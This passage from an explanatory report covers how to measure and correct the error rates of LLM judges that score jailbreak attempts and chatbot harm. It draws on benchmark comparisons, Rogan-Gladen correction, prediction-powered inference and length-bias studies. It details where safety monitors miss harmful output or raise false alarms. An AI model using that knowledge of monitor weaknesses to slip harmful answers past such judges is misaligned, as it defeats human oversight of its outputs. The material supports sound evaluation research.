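| Evaluator | Successful jailbreaks found (of 73) | False alarms (of 257) | Accuracy |
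|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 65 | 15 | 93.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 85.5% |
| Always answers "failed" | 0 | 0 | 77.9% |

The HarmBench classifier, which appears in both studies, was right on 88.3% of JailbreakQR but did little better than chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A difference between old and new judges therefore can't fully explain the gap in results. The absence of refusals can't fully explain it either, because JailMeter-Eva has none and the leading evaluators still did well on it.

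The most likely cause is that *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a judge to pick the responses, which filled its sample with cases that mislead judges. The definitions of harm may also differ. Its raters counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions wouldn't work, whereas several of Mu's evaluators check for useful content. Measuring how much each difference matters would require a random sample of responses labelled under both definitions.

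Mu's results may somewhat overstate agreement with human judgement, because each dataset came from a team that had also built one of the evaluators. JADES had this advantage on JailbreakQR, so its first place on JailMeter-Eva is better evidence. A developer who chose JADES using JailbreakQR alone could treat JailMeter-Eva as a confirmation set, and the 95.2% figure would then be free of selection bias. However, StrongREJECT was only seven responses behind, so the order of the top two is less certain than their lead over JailbreakBench.

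Mu's ranking can help a developer decide which evaluators to try, but the error rates won't necessarily apply to the developer's own transcripts. The confirmation set needs labelled transcripts from each chatbot and each kind of test to detect a drop in accuracy. With 30 labels per group and 85% agreement, each group's figure has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the set would reveal a collapse like the one in *A Coin Flip for Safety* but not a small decline.

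### Measuring agreement on the decision itself

A judge can agree well with people across a whole dataset and still be poor at the decision a developer needs to make. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers, each with a reference quality score. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the task was to pick the best of the four.

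Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Landesberg then subtracted each prompt's average from its answers' scores, which leaves only the differences between answers to the same prompt. The correlation fell to 0.27. To measure how useful the judge's choices were, Landesberg calculated

recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best answers − average quality of random picks)

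The judge recovered 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and a judge can recognise those prompts even if it can't pick the best of four answers. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

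A safety judge can fail in the same way. Suppose half the transcripts are about weapons and 80% of those are harmful, while the other half are about cooking and all harmless. A judge that flags every weapons transcript agrees with people 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80, but it doesn't distinguish harmful answers about weapons from refusals. If a new version of the chatbot halves the harmful share of weapons answers to 40%, the judge still flags 50% of all transcripts and the developer sees no improvement.

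Ties made GPT-5's choices worse. It used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of the pairs of similar answers. When it was asked to compare two answers directly, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. The 7,000 included 500 easy pairs, which raised the recovery figures. Landesberg also found that direct comparison didn't always help in stricter tests with four answers.

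Landesberg accepts that an overall agreement figure can be suitable for comparing whole models across many prompts. A developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot is safer than the old one could check the judge on pairs of answers to the same request, one from each chatbot. But if the judge will block individual answers before users see them, the developer needs to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity on single answers.

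The decision can also depend on many verdicts at once, as in evaluations that count a request as successful for the attacker if the judge flags any one of 100 responses. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses 63% of the time, so its specificity falls from 99% per response to 37% per request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

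### Correcting the harm rate for the judge's errors

If the developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true harm rate from the share of transcripts it flags. The flagged share consists of harmful transcripts that the judge caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

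true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. With 12% of transcripts flagged, the formula gives

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%

The judge flagged 888 of the 7,400 transcripts. About 553 of those are harmful and 335 are false alarms. The judge missed another 138 harmful ones, so the true number of harmful transcripts is about 691.

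The direction of the error depends on how common harm is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw share is too high when the true rate is below

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

and too low when it is above. For this judge the crossover is 20%. By its first set of labels, FAR.AI's evaluator had few false alarms and many misses, so its crossover would be only about 9%.

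The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and selection can inflate these just as it inflates agreement. The next table shows the result when the true values are still 0.80 and 0.95, but the developer uses inflated estimates from the same labels used to choose the judge.

| Sensitivity used | Specificity used | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 9.3% |
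| 0.80 | 0.98 | 12.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 8.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 11.4% |

Overestimating specificity makes the chatbot look more harmful, because the formula counts some false alarms as real harm, while overestimating sensitivity makes it look safer, because the formula allows for too few misses. Since over 90% of the transcripts are harmless, each percentage point of error in specificity changes the result by about 1.2 points, compared with about 0.1 for sensitivity.

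Errors of this size are plausible but not typical. A set of 300 labels would include about 272 harmless transcripts and 28 harmful ones, giving standard errors of 1.3 points for specificity and 7.6 for sensitivity. If 50 equally good variants had independent errors, picking the one with the highest measured specificity would inflate that estimate by about three points, according to the earlier formula for the winner's curse. Picking the variant with the highest overall agreement would usually inflate the specificity estimate less.

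The developer therefore shouldn't estimate the judge's error rates from the labels used to choose the judge, unless they correct for the selection. They can get both the agreement figure and the error rates from a single run on the confirmation set.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference reaches an estimate of the harm rate without using sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's total differs from people's on the labelled transcripts, and removes that difference from the judge's total on the rest:

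1. Run the judge on the 7,400 unlabelled transcripts. It flags 12%.
2. Compare its verdicts with the human labels on the 300 confirmation transcripts. Suppose it flags 36 and people call 28 harmful, so it flags 8 too many, or 2.7% of the 300.
3. Subtract the difference: 12% − 2.7% = 9.3%.

As a formula,

estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled transcripts − (judge's rate − human rate on labelled transcripts)

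A tuned version controls how much the judge contributes:

estimate = human rate on labelled transcripts + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled transcripts − judge's rate on labelled transcripts)

Setting λ = 0 gives the human rate without using the judge, and setting λ = 1 gives the basic method. The best value depends on how informative the judge is, and in this example it is about 0.58.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference gives a less variable estimate than the Rogan–Gladen correction, provided that the labelled transcripts are a random sample. Their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues give these approximate margins of error for the example:

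| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 300 human labels alone | ±3.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.9 points |
| Tuned version | ±2.5 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than the human labels alone, even though it uses verdicts on 7,400 more transcripts. When harm is rare, uncertainty about the false alarm rate outweighs the benefit of the extra transcripts. Lee and colleagues find that corrected judge scores have the greatest advantage over human labels when the true rate is near 50% and the judge is accurate. The tuned version does better in this example, but it narrows the margin only from 3.3 points to 2.5. About 230 more human labels, costing about $9,600, would achieve the same improvement.

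Prediction-powered inference doesn't remove selection bias either. If the judge's false alarm rate on the labelled transcripts were 2% by luck instead of 5%, the estimated difference between the judge and people would be almost zero, and the estimated harm rate would be about 12%.

### When the labelled transcripts differ from the rest

Developers often avoid random samples because harm is rare, so 300 random transcripts may include fewer than 30 harmful ones. They might instead label a sample from an older test in which half the transcripts were harmful, or pick 150 transcripts that the judge flagged and 150 that it didn't. Each choice causes problems for some methods.

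The next table shows three methods applied to the same judge and true harm rate of 9.3%. The third method, conditional calibration, multiplies the number of flagged transcripts by the share of them that people called harmful, does the same for unflagged transcripts, and adds the two results.

| Labelled sample | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | Conditional calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
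| Random | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 9.3% | 19.5% | 26.6% |
| Half flagged, half unflagged | Below 0% | Below 0% | 9.3% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction works when the harmful share changes but the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where the basic form of prediction-powered inference became biased as soon as the shares differed. Picking transcripts by the judge's verdict breaks the Rogan–Gladen correction because it overrepresents flagged transcripts. The judge then appears to catch nearly every harmful transcript and to raise many more false alarms than it really does. If the developer knows how likely each transcript was to enter the sample, they can weight the labels to undo the distortion, after which all three methods work.

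*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same trade-off between Rogan–Gladen and a different method, which learns to convert a judge's scores into the reference ratings. When the share of positive labels changed between the calibration and test data, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was within about 0.007 of the truth on average, while the other method was off by up to 0.14. When the shares matched, the other method's typical error was 0.009, compared with 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen.

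The judge's error rates can also change from one model to another, as they did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Suppose the developer measures the judge's errors on chatbot A and reuses them for chatbot B, which is safer, with a true harm rate of 6% against A's 9.3%. B often explains at length why it is refusing, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of B's harmless answers, compared with 5% of A's. The judge therefore flags 14.2% of all B's answers. Correcting that figure with A's error rates gives B a harm rate of 12.3%, which makes B look more dangerous than A, while correcting it with B's own error rates gives the true 6%.

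Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two LLM judges marked the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro. Fiedler measured each judge's quality with Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

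| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In one subject, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. J is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a low J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. A mistake that shifts the result by one point when J is 1 shifts it by about 11 points when J is 0.09. The 57% accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* corresponds to a J of 0.14, because half the responses in that test were harmful.

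Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model, with a confidence interval, before correcting anything. If the difference between two models' values is clearly not zero, the developer shouldn't share error rates between them. If the interval for the difference includes zero, sharing may still be unsafe, since a small sample can miss a real difference. Prediction-powered inference avoids the problem only because it normally uses labels from the model under test.

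### Using bounds on the judge's errors

With few human labels, the estimated sensitivity and specificity can be far from their true values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts both to a plausible range. Under that restriction, it finds the combination of harm rate, sensitivity and specificity that best explains all the data.

In this study, the bounds come from the same human labels, though they could come from outside knowledge. For each error rate, the researchers calculate an interval with a 75% probability of containing the true value. If the developer's judge found 22 of 28 harmful transcripts and wrongly flagged 14 of 272 harmless ones, the ranges would be roughly 68% to 85% for sensitivity and 4% to 7% for false alarms.

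These ranges quite often exclude the true value, which can bias the estimate, but the estimate varies less from sample to sample. The mean squared error, which combines both effects, was up to about 9% lower than with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, making the typical error up to about 5% smaller. A version that groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and sets separate bounds for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

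The method doesn't protect against selection bias, because a developer who used the labels to choose the judge will place the bounds around inflated values. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover using the same labels for both the bounds and the estimate. They find that errors in the assumed false alarm rate matter most when failures are rare, as in the Rogan–Gladen example.

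### What can't a developer learn without human labels?

Without human labels, the developer can't tell how many of the 12% of transcripts the judge flagged are actually harmful. If the judge never raises false alarms and finds 80% of harmful transcripts, the true rate is 15%. If it wrongly flags 12% of harmless transcripts, the true rate could be zero. Running the judge on a million more transcripts would measure the 12% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

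Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a similar result for judges that compare two answers at a time. Such judges often prefer longer or more elaborate answers, so researchers try to estimate this preference and subtract it. A common model is

chance of preferring A to B = σ(quality of A − quality of B + c × (length of A − length of B) + k)

where σ converts any number into a probability, c is the judge's preference for length, and k is its position bias.

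If we lower c by some amount and raise each answer's quality by the same amount times its length, every predicted probability stays the same. The judge's verdicts therefore can't show whether it likes long answers because they are long or because they are better. In the researchers' tests on 48 sets of real verdicts, collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. (Swapping the order of the answers still reveals the position bias.)

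Software can still produce a "corrected" ranking, but the correction depends on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. If long answers are better, the correction makes the ranking worse. For a safety judge, length and harm may well be related, because detailed instructions for a weapon take more words than a refusal.

The researchers suggest two ways to get the missing information. One is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With at least ten such labels, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 simulated decisions, although the data can't rule out a failure rate of up to 6%. The other is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. Any difference in its verdicts must come from the presentation, because the quality is the same.

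They also tested 15 real judges on sets of 30 answers and measured what share of the five best each judge found. The correction raised that share by 20 to 32 percentage points for five cheaper judges with a strong preference for elaborate answers. It made almost no difference for the most capable judges, because they had little bias to remove.
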